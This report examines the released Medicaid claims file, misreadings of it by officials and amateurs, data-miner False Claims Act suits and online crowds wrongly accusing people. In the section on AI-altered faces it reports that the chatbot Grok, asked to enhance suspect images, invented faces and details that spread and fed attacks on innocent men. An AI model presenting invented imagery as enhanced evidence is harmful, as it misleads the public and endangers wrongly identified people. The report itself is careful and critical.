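DOGE's own team made the personal care mistake when it released the data, publishing a chart that put personal care at the top of Medicaid spending. Guyer and colleagues note that the file leaves out almost 80% of that spending, including $293.8 billion a year for inpatient hospital care. They compare the mistake to leaving the mortgage out of a household budget and concluding that groceries are the biggest expense. Personal care was about 2.5% of Medicaid spending in 2023. If nearly all of it is in the file, it makes up roughly an eighth of the spending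 there, enough to rank first.

Personal care also ranked higher because of how Medicaid groups services into codes. KFF explains that one personal care code covers anything from 15 minutes to an entire day, while psychotherapy has separate codes for visits of 30, 45 and 60 minutes. Splitting a service among several codes makes each code's total smaller.

The same code can make an individual company look dishonest. Its official label is "personal care services, per 15 minutes". *Anomalies in $1.09 Trillion of Medicaid Claims Data*, the public website whose outliers included several government departments, treats each claim as 15 minutes of care. One company on the site received an average of $88.41 per claim. A reader who assumed that each claim covered 15 minutes would conclude that the company charged about $354 an hour. If a typical claim covered a four-hour visit, the rate would be about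 $22 an hour.

Rankings of providers can also mislead amateurs who start with the biggest bills. KFF found that 10 of the 20 largest "providers" in the official example were state or local government agencies, which pay other organisations for care as well as delivering some themselves.

The patient counts are the easiest field to misuse. Each is the number of different people a provider saw in a month, and the file does not show whether January's patients came back in February. A service that sees 100 new people every month for seven years and bills once for each makes 8,400 claims for 8,400 people. *Anomalies in $1.09 Trillion of Medicaid Claims Data* divides all the claims by the number of patients in the busiest month, which would give this service 84 claims per patient instead of one. Using this method, the site lists one county's mental health department at 4,807 claims per patient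 and marks it "critical", though the site notes in its caveats that such ratios are upper limits.

Some apparent patterns come from faults in the records. KFF notes that CMS rated the 2024 spending information for these services as unusable in six states and of high concern in 16 more. Nobody outside the government knows whether those figures went into the file. AcademyHealth, an association of health researchers, reports that total payments fall sharply in November and December 2024, probably because the data is incomplete. A provider whose bills stop in those months can look like a fraudster who disappeared with the money. HHS also removed rows with fewer than 12 claims, so a new service that grows from 10 claims a month to 30 seems to start suddenly.

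Growth can also come from a merger, as it did for the invented clinic. New York provided a much larger example in 2025, when it replaced more than 600 companies that handled the paperwork for home carers with a single one, as the state explained in a letter to CMS (New York State, 2026). The released file ends in 2024, but if HHS extends it by a year, an AI analyst that sorts by growth will probably put the new company near the top, and hundreds of others will seem to have vanished.

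### What people did with it

*Anomalies in $1.09 Trillion of Medicaid Claims Data* tests DOGE's claim about Minnesota by searching the country for what it calls "the Minnesota autism pattern", meaning rapid growth under two billing codes, one for personal care and one for support for people with developmental disabilities. Neither code is limited to autism, and the site has no diagnoses to show whether any of the patients had it. A company that started caring for more elderly people could match the pattern.

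Schieber reports that the watchdog group Open the Books compared each state's total with its population and found little or no correlation. New York received $142 billion over the seven years, more than any other state, although three states have more people. Medicaid covers only people who meet their state's rules, and states choose what to offer them, so the comparison can't distinguish fraud from a generous programme or a poor population.

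Open the Books also found that payments under the main personal care code rose by 144%, from $9.6 billion in 2018 to almost $23.5 billion in 2024. KFF's *Understanding Medicaid Home Care Amid CMS Focus on Potential Fraud and Abuse* (2026) gives several innocent reasons for such growth. The pandemic exposed the dangers of nursing homes, and states responded by offering more care at home and raising carers' pay. The number of people using Medicaid home care grew by more than 750,000 between 2019 and 2023. These changes make the national increase much less suspicious, but they don't rule out fraud by particular companies.

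AINPI's analysis shows how one extra check can remove nearly all the false positives. It searched the file for 6,840 providers whom the federal government currently bans from its health programmes, and found that 1,180 had received Medicaid payments, worth $482 million in total. Comparing the dates showed that only 12 had received money after their bans began, and their payments came to $3.2 million. Without that check, someone could easily have posted the misleading claim that Medicaid had paid half a billion dollars to banned providers.

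The government may have banned some of the other 1,168 for frauds committed in those same years, but the match gave no evidence that they collected money while banned, which is what a reader would naturally infer. Even the 12 are only leads for a state to check. AINPI could separate them from the rest only because the lists of banned providers include dates. An amateur who ranks clinics by growth has no similar field for checking the results.

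### The error about New York

On 3 March 2026 CMS sent New York's governor a letter about possible fraud (CMS, 2026). CMS wrote that about 5.1 million people, nearly three in four of the state's Medicaid patients, had received personal care under the main code in part of 2025. It acknowledged that heavy use might have legitimate reasons. The agency's administrator, Mehmet Oz, was less cautious in a video, where he called that level of use "unheard of". In the accompanying post he told New York to "come clean".

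The true number was about 450,000. In its reply of 3 April, New York corrected CMS and put the share at about 6% of patients. A week later the agency admitted the mistake to the Associated Press. A CMS spokesman blamed a misunderstanding of how New York uses billing codes (Swenson 2026, *‘It’s really slapdash’*). He said the investigation would continue because CMS had other concerns, including the state's high spending per patient.

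Michael Kinnucan of the Fiscal Policy Institute, a think tank in Albany, had already spotted the error and has a simpler explanation. He believes CMS added up monthly counts of patients as if each month brought new people. WXXI News' *What New York has to say about Dr. Oz’s Medicaid fraud allegations* (2026) quotes his analogy of a spreadsheet that counts the people who used your toothbrush each month. Adding up the column would give 12 people a year, even though only you used it. Finger Lakes Public Radio's *Trump administration admits to overestimating New York Medicaid personal care by tenfold* (2026) gives a real example of an organisation that served a little over 1,000 people a month, so six months of its reports would add up to more than 6,000.

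CMS has not confirmed this explanation, but the numbers in its letter are consistent with it. The letter also gave a total of 14.5 million recipients from 2023 to part of 2025, in a state with 6.8 million Medicaid patients. If both totals counted the same people again each month, they would correspond to between 400,000 and a little over 500,000 people a month, depending on how much of 2025 the CMS data covered.

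Anyone who compared the 14.5 million with the 6.8 million on the same page would have seen that something was wrong. They could also have checked KFF's February brief, which estimated that just over 5 million people nationwide used Medicaid home care. Kinnucan said a phone call could have cleared up the numbers.

The letter's figures for adult day care centres are also odd. CMS flagged a service as "spiking" if its average monthly billing had risen by at least 50% and it had billed at least $100,000 in the latest three months. Adult day care centres were flagged for billing $52.7 million in three months, an increase of 106%. But the letter also gives total payments of $1.21 billion for the same service since the start of 2023, an average of more than $100 million a quarter, which is about twice the amount flagged as a spike. The letter does not explain the difference. The recent months may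 have been incomplete, or the smaller figure may have covered only some of the centres.

CMS had more recent data than the public file contains and staff who know Medicaid well, but it still published a number more than ten times too high. An amateur using the public file could make the same mistake about a single company, because that file also counts patients by the month. New York had a Medicaid director, an inspector general and a press office to answer the charge, and the correction still took over a month. A small clinic would have far fewer people to answer a similar charge.

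### The case for publishing the data

Many critics of the release want the data to be public. Guyer and colleagues write that publication "should have been unequivocally good news", and object mainly to the missing documentation and the claim that fraud would be easy to find. Big Muddy Blog's *US Medicaid data gets DOGE'd* (2026) presents the political framing as partisan but calls the file "a genuine advance in transparency". Journalists and researchers can now study a huge programme without its administrators' permission.

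Outsiders have found Medicaid fraud that officials missed. Matthews cites Texas, which once spent more Medicaid money on braces for children than all the other states combined. A local television station exposed the problem, and Matthews thinks public data might have drawn attention to it sooner. The comparison between states was informative because no plausible difference in population or policy could explain so large a gap.

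There is also real fraud to find. KFF reports 298 fraud convictions involving personal care attendants in the 2024 fiscal year, or 36% of all fraud convictions won by the states' Medicaid fraud units. Minnesota closed an entire housing programme because of fraud and has been inspecting autism centres. Federal prosecutors think that losses in the state could exceed $9 billion. These cases weaken the objection that amateurs are chasing something imaginary, but they don't show that the file helps to catch fraud. Minnesota uncovered fraud in its home care programmes in 2024, long before the release. DOGE claimed that the file would have made the autism fraud easy to detect, but only after everyone knew where to look, and it did not say how many honest providers the same search would have flagged.

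### Luke Rosiak's reporting from Ohio

The most influential work based on the file is by Luke Rosiak, a reporter for the conservative website The Daily Wire. He has covered government waste for nearly 20 years and writes his own programs to analyse records, so he is far from a typical amateur. In May 2026 he published a series on home care companies in Columbus, Ohio, and he later testified about it to House and Senate committees.

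Rosiak told the Senate committee that federal business loans first made him suspicious. People who ran home care companies had also run unrelated businesses, and some had defaulted on their loans. The Medicaid file showed him what their companies were billing. One building housed 94 Medicaid companies that had billed more than $66 million over several years, and a single landlord owned seven others with about 300 companies and more than $250 million in billing. He and a colleague visited the buildings and found almost all the offices empty. Some had signs saying that staff were out at lunch, although months of post had piled up. Court and licensing records led him to owners with past fraud convictions.

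His method resembles what the professionals recommend. He combined several kinds of evidence that could have contradicted one another, and he questioned at least some of the owners. Anyone can check an owner's criminal record or a ban by the nursing board, and either is a fair reason to ask why Medicaid approved the company.

Other parts of the evidence are weaker than they sound. Home carers work in their clients' homes, so an empty office is much weaker evidence of fraud at a home care company than an empty playroom is at a nursery. The 94 companies in one building billed an average of about $700,000 each over several years, which is not obviously excessive for a business that employs carers. Rosiak also testified that 15% of Ohio's home health care "took place" in four square miles of Columbus. The file does not record where care takes place, so the figure presumably refers to companies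 with offices in that area. They could have clustered there because offices were cheap.

Rosiak (2026) went further in his House testimony, saying that "most of the money being spent on this program is likely fraud". Neither the file nor the visits can support that estimate. He investigated companies because they looked suspicious, so his findings can't be generalised to the rest. He also objects to the programme paying people to look after their own relatives. That may be bad policy, but it is not fraud if the rules allow it and the relative does the work.

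Politicians reacted within days. Vice President JD Vance called the allegations shocking "if true" and told his anti-fraud task force to investigate, according to NTD's *Ohio Faces Scrutiny Over $1 Billion in Medicaid for In-Home Care*. The House Oversight Committee (2026) relied on the series in a letter to Ohio's Medicaid department. The letter also cited a news report that the state's governor denied the claims.

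On 4 June, officials announced charges against 14 people in Ohio. *Fourteen people accused in Ohio of scams on Medicaid, COVID money* (Kasler, 2026) puts the alleged thefts at more than $50 million, including pandemic relief and money taken from victims of dating scams. *Right-wing media’s focus on fraud paves the way for cuts to Medicaid*, published by Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group hostile to the series, cites a newspaper report that about $30 million of this was alleged Medicaid fraud. The charges came a month after Rosiak's first article, but fraud investigations usually take longer than that, so some of these may have started before it. None of these accounts establishes that the file led investigators to the defendants, and the charges alone do not establish guilt.

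### Risks to named providers

LeadingAge, an association of organisations that care for older people, urged scepticism about claims of fraud based only on this data. Such claims could hurt its members, so it has an interest in taking this position. But KFF and AcademyHealth, which do not bill Medicaid for care, reached much the same view. AcademyHealth said that HHS supplied no user guide and that nobody outside the government knows how the department combined the underlying records.

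Davis warns that the release exposes providers to reputational damage whether or not they have done anything wrong. AcademyHealth also warns of harassment, which better statistics would not prevent. The file links provider numbers to the services billed, so people who object to a lawful treatment, such as gender-affirming care, could use it to find the providers who offer that treatment. Some providers might leave Medicaid as a result, and their patients would lose care.

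A user guide would prevent some of the mistakes described above, such as adding up monthly patient counts or mistaking a county for a clinic, but it would not supply diagnoses or visit records. Publishing those in detail could compromise patients' privacy, so the public file will probably always lack much of the evidence that could clear an honest provider.

### No count of accusations or discoveries

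Nobody has published a count of the false accusations people made using the file, or of the frauds they were the first to find in it. Guyer and colleagues write that "wannabe sleuths" made "confident but often inaccurate accusations", but give no examples or figures. There is also no public record of a conviction that began with someone searching the file. The Ohio charges come closest, but their origin is unclear.

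Both numbers would be hard to establish. States seldom announce that they investigated a tip and found nothing wrong, and cleared providers have little reason to remind people of the accusation. Fraud cases can take years to reach a verdict, and the file first appeared less than ten months ago.

The role of AI is just as poorly documented. Guyer and colleagues mock the idea of finding fraud with "AI bots and a long weekend" but do not identify anyone who did this. The websites that accept typed questions show that the tools exist, but they do not publish users' questions or the names of anyone those users went on to accuse. *Anomalies in $1.09 Trillion of Medicaid Claims Data* names its database software but does not state whether an AI wrote the queries. Rosiak's Senate testimony does not mention AI.

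A researcher could start by collecting the posts that named a provider in the two weeks before HHS took the file down. The researcher could later use court records and the federal list of banned providers to identify some of the correct accusations. Identifying the false ones would also require states to disclose which of the named providers they had investigated and cleared.

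## Lawsuits by outsiders who search public data for fraud

Someone who finds suspicious payments in public data can go to court instead of posting about them. The False Claims Act, a federal law against cheating the government, lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. Such a suit still accuses a named business, but a judge and government lawyers see the accusation before the public does. The Justice Department also counts these suits, while nobody has counted the accusations people have made using the Medicaid file.

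### From a sealed complaint to a reward

Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money must pay three times the government's loss plus penalties under the False Claims Act. Lawyers call a private suit under the Act a "qui tam" action and the person who brings it a "relator". The relator need not be a victim of the fraud (Maxman and St. Julien, 2026, *AI Data Mining Is Changing FCA Enforcement*). Relators used to be mostly employees, competitors and others with inside knowledge. Data miners are outsiders who search public data for fraud to file such suits.

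The relator gives the evidence to the Justice Department and files the complaint under seal, which keeps it secret from the public and the accused. The seal lasts at least 60 days, and judges often extend it for much longer. Meanwhile the department must investigate, and it can obtain records that the relator has never seen. If the department then joins the suit, it takes over the case, and the relator usually gets 15% to 25% of the money recovered. If it declines, the relator can continue alone for a share of 25% to 30%. The department can also ask the judge to dismiss the suit, even if the relator objects.

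If the man with the billing file had sued the clinic instead of posting about it, government lawyers would have asked for the clinic's records, seen the takeover papers and probably declined to join. The owner might have had to pay a lawyer, but no strangers would have called the front desk. This protection is temporary. The seal exists mainly to keep an investigation secret from its target, and the complaint usually becomes public once the government decides whether to join. The public court file would then name the clinic, but it would also show that the government declined the case.

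### How many suits there are, and how many succeed

Relators filed 980 suits in fiscal 2024 and 1,297 in fiscal 2025, both records, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B*. The department's *FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints* (2026) reports more than 780 in the first seven months of fiscal 2026. At that pace, the full-year total would be about 1,340, only slightly more than in 2025. Data miners have filed more than 45% of the suits since the start of fiscal 2024, or about 1,400.

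In recent years the government has pursued about 22% of all qui tam suits. The Justice Department gives no separate figure for data miners and does not say how many of their suits it declined or had dismissed. Arnold & Porter (2020) wrote that the department had used its dismissal power against some data-mined suits, especially where relators had gathered information in dubious ways, but that many went ahead. Bradley's *False Claims Act*, a law firm's review of 2025, lists more dismissals among the developments to watch for in 2026.

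Not all of the 78% of suits that the government declined were false accusations. Relators who continued without the government recovered $2.29 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, which takes the whistleblowers' side. But Covington (2026) notes that six cases made up nearly 60% of all the money reported that year, and that judgments worth more than $2.8 billion were under appeal. The total is therefore weak evidence about a typical suit that the government declined.

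The best evidence on data miners comes from pandemic business loans. The government published data on the borrowers, and data miners used it to file many suits. The Justice Department counts about 840 settlements and judgments over pandemic relief, worth more than $850 million. It started more than three-quarters of those cases itself, using more detailed, nonpublic data. It infers that private suits succeeded less often.

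That inference depends on how many private suits were filed, which the department does not say. Private suits produced fewer than 210 of the 840 successes, and 200 wins would be a good record out of 300 suits but a poor one out of 2,000. King & Spalding's *DOJ Announces New Initiative to Prioritize Working with Certain “Data Miner” Relators* (2026) mistakenly reports the private suits' share of successful cases as a share of the money.

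### How courts test a statistical accusation

Courts examine a fraud complaint before the accuser can demand internal documents. The judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they make fraud plausible. Under Rule 9(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the complaint must also be specific, which usually means stating who did what, when and where. Data miners find both requirements hard to meet because public data rarely shows what happened to an individual patient.

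Integra Med Analytics, a data company in Texas, sued two large hospital systems after finding that both recorded three complications unusually often: severe malnutrition, respiratory failure and encephalopathy (a brain disorder). Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals more for patients with major complications, and one extra diagnosis code can add thousands of dollars to a bill.

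In the first case, the Fifth Circuit's *Integra Med Analytics, L.L.C. v. Baylor Scott & White Health* (2020), Integra alleged $61.8 million in false claims. It said that differences in patients, doctors, counties and regions could not explain Baylor's high rates, and concluded that the cause was fraud. The appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit because the statistics also fitted a lawful and "obvious alternative explanation". CMS had changed the codes in 2007 and said openly that it expected hospitals to document complications more fully and earn more as a result. Integra's own figures showed other hospitals moving in the same direction. By 2017 they recorded severe malnutrition more often than Baylor had in 2015, so Baylor could have adapted sooner.

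The second case was the Ninth Circuit's *Integra Med Analytics LLC v. Providence Health & Services* (2021). Providence had recorded at least one of the three complications on about 17% of its Medicare claims, compared with 10% at other hospitals. Integra calculated that the chance of the difference being due to luck was less than 1 in 100,000. The court accepted that it wasn't luck, but reasoned that an honest hospital would also record more complications if it hired consultants to improve its billing, as Providence had. It ordered this suit dismissed too.

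The Ninth Circuit also described how Integra used averages to label individual claims false. Integra did so if Providence used a code more than twice as often as other hospitals, or at a rate three percentage points higher. In one of the court's examples, the national rate is 55% and Providence's is 59%. Even if fraud explained the whole difference, about 55 of every 59 claims with that code would be genuine, and the rates would not show which four were false.

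Both courts asked whether the complaint contained facts that tended to exclude the lawful explanation, skilful billing. They did not decide whether fraud was more likely. A high rate of lucrative codes helps to distinguish a fraudulent hospital from an average honest one, but hardly from an honest one with expert billing staff, where the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Integra's calculation about luck couldn't help to distinguish fraud from expert billing.

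The rulings allow statistics to be used alongside other evidence, and they do not establish that the hospitals' bills were correct. The Fifth Circuit contrasted the Baylor case with another of Integra's suits, in which a physical therapist recalled being told to record 15 minutes for evaluations that took 45 and to bill the rest as therapy. It also cited a customs case about imported pipe fittings that lacked required markings, in which the relator had photographs of unmarked pipes, a witness and shipping records as well as statistics. In the Baylor case, a former employee had spoken of pressure to code unethically, but the complaint did not specify the instructions.

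Integra Med Analytics (2020) asked the Supreme Court how far a relator must go to exclude innocent explanations, but the court declined to hear the case, according to Mondaq. The question matters because the records that could exclude an innocent explanation are usually inside the hospital, and a relator who proceeds without the government can't demand them until the complaint survives a motion to dismiss. The test protects both honest hospitals that are good at billing and dishonest ones whose figures look the same.

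The American Hospital Association (2020) warned the Ninth Circuit that "opportunistic" suits would flood the courts if relators could rely mainly on statistics. Integra lost, but filings still rose. Sidley's *DOJ's FOCUS Initiative* traces the growth in data mining to the aftermath of the pandemic and its loans. In loan cases, public data can be much stronger evidence than an unusual billing rate. Suppose a loan programme accepts only firms with fewer than 500 employees, and a borrower's annual report for the year it applied lists 900. The report directly contradicts the loan application, though the investigator still needs to check how the programme counts employees and whether it allows exceptions.

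Data miners with good evidence can also lose because the allegations are already public. King & Spalding explain that courts will dismiss a private suit if substantially the same allegations have already appeared in certain public sources, such as government reports or the news media. An "original source" with independent knowledge is exempt, but in 2025 the appeals court in Washington, D.C. denied this exemption to someone who had relied on data available to everyone. The Ninth Circuit left open whether everything online counts as news media. If it does, someone who posts an accusation before suing could lose the reward, so data miners have a reason not to publish first.

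### The FOCUS initiative

On 30 April 2026 the Justice Department announced an initiative called Fraud Oversight through Careful Use of Statistics, or FOCUS. Its guidance for data miners calls for much of what the courts had found missing from Integra's complaints. Before filing, data miners should consider alternative explanations and be able to show how the data, together with other evidence, suggests both that a claim was false and that the defendant knew it. They should also learn the eligibility rules of the programme in question, and find partners who can help if they don't understand them.

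Data miners can meet the Justice Department's civil fraud lawyers to explain their methods, but they don't have to before filing. In the department's *Civil Division Announces FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints*, Deputy Assistant Attorney General Brenna Jenny said data miners should be prepared to explain "how they validate their findings". The department welcomes AI and expects many of the best data miners to use the most advanced models.

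FOCUS sets no new penalty for a weak complaint. The department promises to give priority to data miners who show rigour, so others can expect less attention, but it must still investigate their complaints. The guidance does not mention the department's power to seek dismissal, though LexBlog (2026) says the initiative may open new routes to early dismissal.

The guidance also calls for data signals with "a reasonable correlation to fraud", which is a low standard when fraud is rare. The test in the hypothetical Medicaid example would meet it, although 85% of its flags were wrong. Under the guidance, data miners need not say how many honest businesses their method flags or how many tests they ran before finding a suspect. The department's lawyers could get both numbers by pressing Jenny's question about validation.

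Law firms disagree about the likely effect. Arnold & Porter (2026) expects more suits because the department is openly inviting outsiders to search claims data. Maxman and St. Julien see an effort to separate real signs of fraud from statistical noise. The department published its 2025 figures in January 2026, so the next annual count may come soon, but it will include only five months under FOCUS.

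### What lawyers say about AI and false allegations

Most published commentary on these suits comes from law firms that defend companies and get more work as filings increase. *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* (Bantz, 2026) quotes several of their lawyers. One of them, Agustin Orozco of Crowell & Moring, said False Claims Act cases had grown from half of Orozco's workload to perhaps 80%.

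Scott Marrah of Reed Smith told Bantz that allegations that would once have filled a paragraph now run to 10 or 20 pages with citations, which he took as a clear sign of AI. His impression comes from one practice and doesn't measure how many relators use AI. Joe Whitley of Womble Bond Dickinson said the longer documents take more time to rebut. Gejaa Gobena, a former federal fraud prosecutor, described government lawyers as "deluged".

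The lawyers worry about false allegations but offer few examples. In the most detailed one in Bantz's article, the government misread data showing that one of Marrah's clients was an outlier and subpoenaed the client. Officials listened to the client's explanation, and the investigation appears to have ended. Douglas Baruch of Morgan Lewis fears that well-funded data miners will be less willing to stop, and will continue their suits alone after the government declines to join. Some companies cannot afford to defend such a suit, so an honest company might settle.

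Lawyers who represent whistleblowers emphasise what data miners can contribute. One such firm, Constantine Cannon, called it a potential "watershed moment" when the government joined one of Integra's suits for the first time, in 2021, in a case against a group of nursing homes in New York. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Files Suit Against Eleven Skilled Nursing Facilities*, the government's complaint cited unusual figures and also alleged that managers had told staff to keep patients longer than necessary. The announcement describes only allegations, but public billing data would not contain such instructions, so the case illustrates how an outsider's statistics can lead investigators to other kinds of evidence.

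Maxman and St. Julien advise companies to search their own public data as a data miner would and to document the lawful reasons for anything that looks odd. A hospital system can pay people to do this every year, but a small clinic probably can't. It could at least keep its takeover papers easy to find.

### Data mining as a business

The rewards can be small and slow to arrive. According to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*, Integra sued a group of nursing facilities in Illinois in January 2020 and signed a settlement with three of them in April 2026. The government had alleged that these facilities billed for therapy that patients did not need. The Justice Department's *Three Affiliated Skilled Nursing Facilities to Pay $300,000* explains that the $300,000 was based on what they could afford, and that nobody had determined whether they were liable. Integra received $45,000.

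Even so, a data miner could make money with a method that is usually wrong. The settlements and judgments over pandemic relief averaged about $1 million, and a 15% reward on that would be $150,000. If AI reduced the cost of preparing and filing a suit to $5,000 (an invented figure), one success in 30 would cover the cost of all 30. The data miner would not pay for the government's time on the other 29 suits, or the legal fees of any honest businesses sued in them.

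Some features of the system discourage weak suits. Courts generally require a relator to have a lawyer, and a lawyer who gets paid only if the suit succeeds has good reason to refuse weak cases. A judge can also make a relator who continues without the government and loses pay the defendant's legal costs, if the suit was clearly frivolous or meant to harass. Someone who posts an accusation online needs no lawyer's approval, though they may face a defamation claim.

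The Antifraud Company has built a business on these rewards. Reason's *This College Dropout Thinks His AI Startup Can Do What Elon Musk* profiles its co-founder Alex Shieh, who as a student at Brown University used AI and public data to build a website listing the university's nearly 4,000 administrators. The company uses machine learning to search market data, and language models to read patents, regulations and contracts. It also interviews people affected by the practices it investigates, and gives full-time investigative journalists access to its engineers and AI tools. Interviews can supply explanations that the data lacks, so this approach should work better than a ranking alone. The company had found $250 million in "potential fraud" within months of its launch, but these are suspicions, and Reason reports no money recovered.

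Businesses like this depend on a law whose future is uncertain. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that the Act's provisions for private suits are unconstitutional, and the Justice Department was still appealing the ruling in February 2026. WilmerHale's *False Claims Act Year in Review* (2026) describes enforcement of the Act as at risk. If higher courts agreed with the judge, data miners would lose the reward and the sealed procedure that comes with it. Some would presumably give up, but others might instead publish the names of those they suspect.

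## People and businesses wrongly accused by online crowds

Someone who names a suspect online doesn't file a sealed complaint or go through government lawyers, so the accused may first hear of the accusation from angry strangers. Crowds accused people this way well before they had AI. On 15 April 2013, two bombs at the Boston Marathon killed three people, and users of the discussion site Reddit began searching photographs of spectators for men with backpacks. Three days later, the FBI published pictures of two suspects. According to The Washington Post, officials did so partly to protect people whom newspapers and amateurs had wrongly identified as suspects.

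The pictures also led to a false accusation against Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student who had been missing for a month, because some people thought he looked like one of the suspects. Early on 19 April, people on Twitter wrote that Boston police had named him over their radio. Journalists repeated the claim, although nobody has since found his name in the recordings. The Facebook page his family had set up to look for him attracted so much abuse that they took it down. Within hours, police identified the bombers as two brothers with no connection to him. Reddit apologised to the family. On 23 April, police recovered Tripathi's body from a river in Providence, and he had probably died before the bombing.

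The crowd's only evidence was that the man was missing and looked slightly like the suspect. Thousands of Americans are missing at any time, so his disappearance was weak evidence, but it fit the theory that he was in hiding. It also meant that he could not come forward with an alibi.

### Faces altered by AI

After a gunman killed the right-wing activist Charlie Kirk at a Utah university in September 2025, the FBI published security-camera images of a man in a cap and sunglasses. Users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, to enhance them. According to PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter*, Grok produced an image of a different person. It also replaced the flag on the man's shirt with a white patch of random shapes. When one user asked for better quality, Grok produced an image of a man who looked like Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela.

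A sheriff's office in Utah shared one of these pictures, with Grok's watermark still on it, as a "much clearer image of the suspect". It later edited the post to say that the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced. DW's *Fact check* (2025) points out two other signs of AI alteration, a wristwatch that wasn't in the original image and a meaningless symbol on the man's cap.

Police then arrested a suspect and released his mugshot. People compared it with the AI picture, saw a different chin, nose and mouth, and claimed that the FBI had the wrong man. But AI had invented the face in the picture, so it was not reliable evidence for identifying a suspect or ruling one out. Neither PolitiFact nor DW reports that the picture led anyone to accuse an innocent member of the public.

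On 7 January 2026, a masked immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. By that night, people were sharing a face that Grok had invented to "unmask" him, along with the name Steve Grove. The next morning, strangers were attacking at least two innocent men of that name. NPR could not establish where the name had come from (*AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*, 2026).

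One of the two people wrongly accused was the newspaper publisher whose case introduced Cooper and Farid's experiment on masked faces. The other owned a gun shop in Missouri. According to *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026), he resembled the man in the AI pictures but had never been to Minnesota. He told a local newspaper that he never goes by "Steve" and has 20 inches of hair. Meta removed his personal Facebook account during the uproar and quickly rejected his appeal. The publisher's newspaper, the Minnesota Star Tribune, said in a statement that the agent had no known affiliation with it. It blamed a "coordinated online disinformation campaign", though a crowd repeating a rumour could have produced the same flood of posts without coordination.

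Reporters found the agent's real name in public records. The vice president and the homeland security secretary had both mentioned that a car had dragged the agent in an earlier incident in June, and a federal court filing described such an incident and named the officer. This was better evidence of the agent's identity than the jaw in Grok's image, because very few agents can have been dragged by a car that June and a great many men have a similar jaw.

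The same habit can distort other evidence. After federal agents killed a second person in Minneapolis that month, the government released a photograph of a gun it said it had taken from him. People used AI to sharpen blurry video, hoping to match the gun, but the tools produced a detailed image of a weapon that looked different. Giancarlo Fiorella of the investigative group Bellingcat describes the episode in CP24's *Here's how AI enhanced photos created fake news surrounding the Minnesota shootings* (2026) and says such images are becoming more common because the tools are so easy to get.

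In August 2026 a gunman opened fire at a restaurant in Idaho and then killed himself. A picture supposedly showing him with his weapon soon appeared online. An account on X called it "enhanced", more than 1.4 million people viewed the post, and the New York Post published the image. In *Alleged images of In-N-Out gunman Chad Williams have signs of AI manipulation* (2026), Tuquero traces the image to a blurrier picture on Facebook and Reddit. The hands on the rifle were distorted, and the face did not match a college photograph of the gunman that ABC News published. Police had already named the gunman, and Tuquero reports no false accusation against anyone else. If the picture had come out before he was identified, a man who resembled it could have been falsely accused, as the gun shop owner was.

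### Day-care providers picked from public lists

Amateurs looking for day-care fraud in the winter of 2025 began with lists of licensed businesses, whereas people investigating a shooting at least know that a crime took place.

In late December the conservative YouTuber Nick Shirley posted a 43-minute video about Somali-owned day-care centres in Minnesota. He claimed to have uncovered $110 million in fraud during visits to 10 centres, according to FOX 9's *Minnesota officials respond to day care fraud viral video*. Shirley told the House Judiciary Committee that a man who had been investigating the subject for years gave him the centres' locations, enrolment and state funding. At the first centre, which had received over $1 million in 2025, he found blacked-out windows, a broken doorbell and no footprints in the snow. Nobody was there, although the centre was open according to its sign.

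Checking payments against a visit is better than relying on either alone, but a locked door proves little at a day care, and the $110 million total is hard to believe. *2 Minnesota daycare operators plead guilty to fraud schemes* (Meigs Independent Press) reports that the state's best-funded day care received $3.7 million from the child-care programme in 2025, so ten centres could have received at most $37 million that year. If the $110 million came from that programme alone, then even at the maximum rate, every payment to all ten centres must have been fraudulent for about three years.

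State officials replied that inspectors had visited every centre in the video within the previous six months and found children there, Fox News reported. Inspectors then returned to nine of the centres and found children at eight, while the ninth had not yet opened for the day, according to CBS News. Some owners also let reporters in, as The Minnesota Star Tribune's *We went to the day cares Nick Shirley did* (2026) describes, while many threats arrived from people who had seen the video.

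The inspections were strong evidence against the claim that the centres had no children. They could not rule out fraud, because a centre with 40 children can bill for 60. WCBM reported in *Minnesota agency gives update on childcare centers seen in viral video* that the state still had investigations open at four of the centres.

In July 2026 the owner of one centre in the video pleaded guilty to two federal charges. She admitted taking more than $850,000 for children's meals as part of the Feeding Our Future fraud, according to KFGO's *Daycare owner pleads guilty to two fraud charges* (2026). The other charge concerned $4.6 million in child-care funds. The Miami Herald reported that prosecutors alleged she had falsely claimed to collect the co-payments that parents owe. Filming from the pavement could not have shown whether she collected them.

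Shirley's supporters can fairly say that at least one of his ten suspects was a fraudster, but it is less clear how much his video contributed to the charges against this owner. Federal prosecutors had brought the first charges in the meals case in September 2022, and The Minnesota Star Tribune counted the owner as its 79th defendant. The video may have contributed more to the child-care charge, but the published accounts do not establish what prompted it. In October, President Trump gave Shirley $10,000 as the White House launched a $25 million programme to pay for fraud tips, according to CBS News' *Trump presents $10,000 check to Nick Shirley* (2026).

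People in other states started searching within days of the video. In Washington, Kristen Magnuson filtered the state's public directory of child-care providers by language and posted a list of 539 that she said gave Somali as their primary language. Elon Musk responded, "They are fraud-maxxing this exploit" (Creitz, 2026, *Washington officials blast conservatives for Minnesota-style day care fraud claims*). She may have misread the directory. National Review's *Washington State's Somali-Run Daycare Centers Take in Millions of Taxpayer Dollars* found 283 providers with Somali as their primary language that month, but more than 500 that listed it among the languages they spoke.

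Either way, the filter selected people by language. The argument for suspecting them came from Minnesota, where, by National Review's count, 85 of the 98 people charged with fraud by early January were of Somali descent. This repeats the prosecutor's fallacy by treating the share of defendants who are Somali as if it were the share of Somali providers who commit fraud. Those 85 people are about one in 900 of Minnesota's estimated 76,000 residents of Somali descent. The share among day-care owners could be much higher, but an investigator can't calculate it from the number of defendants. Washington also has its own rules and inspectors, so Minnesota's rate may not apply there.

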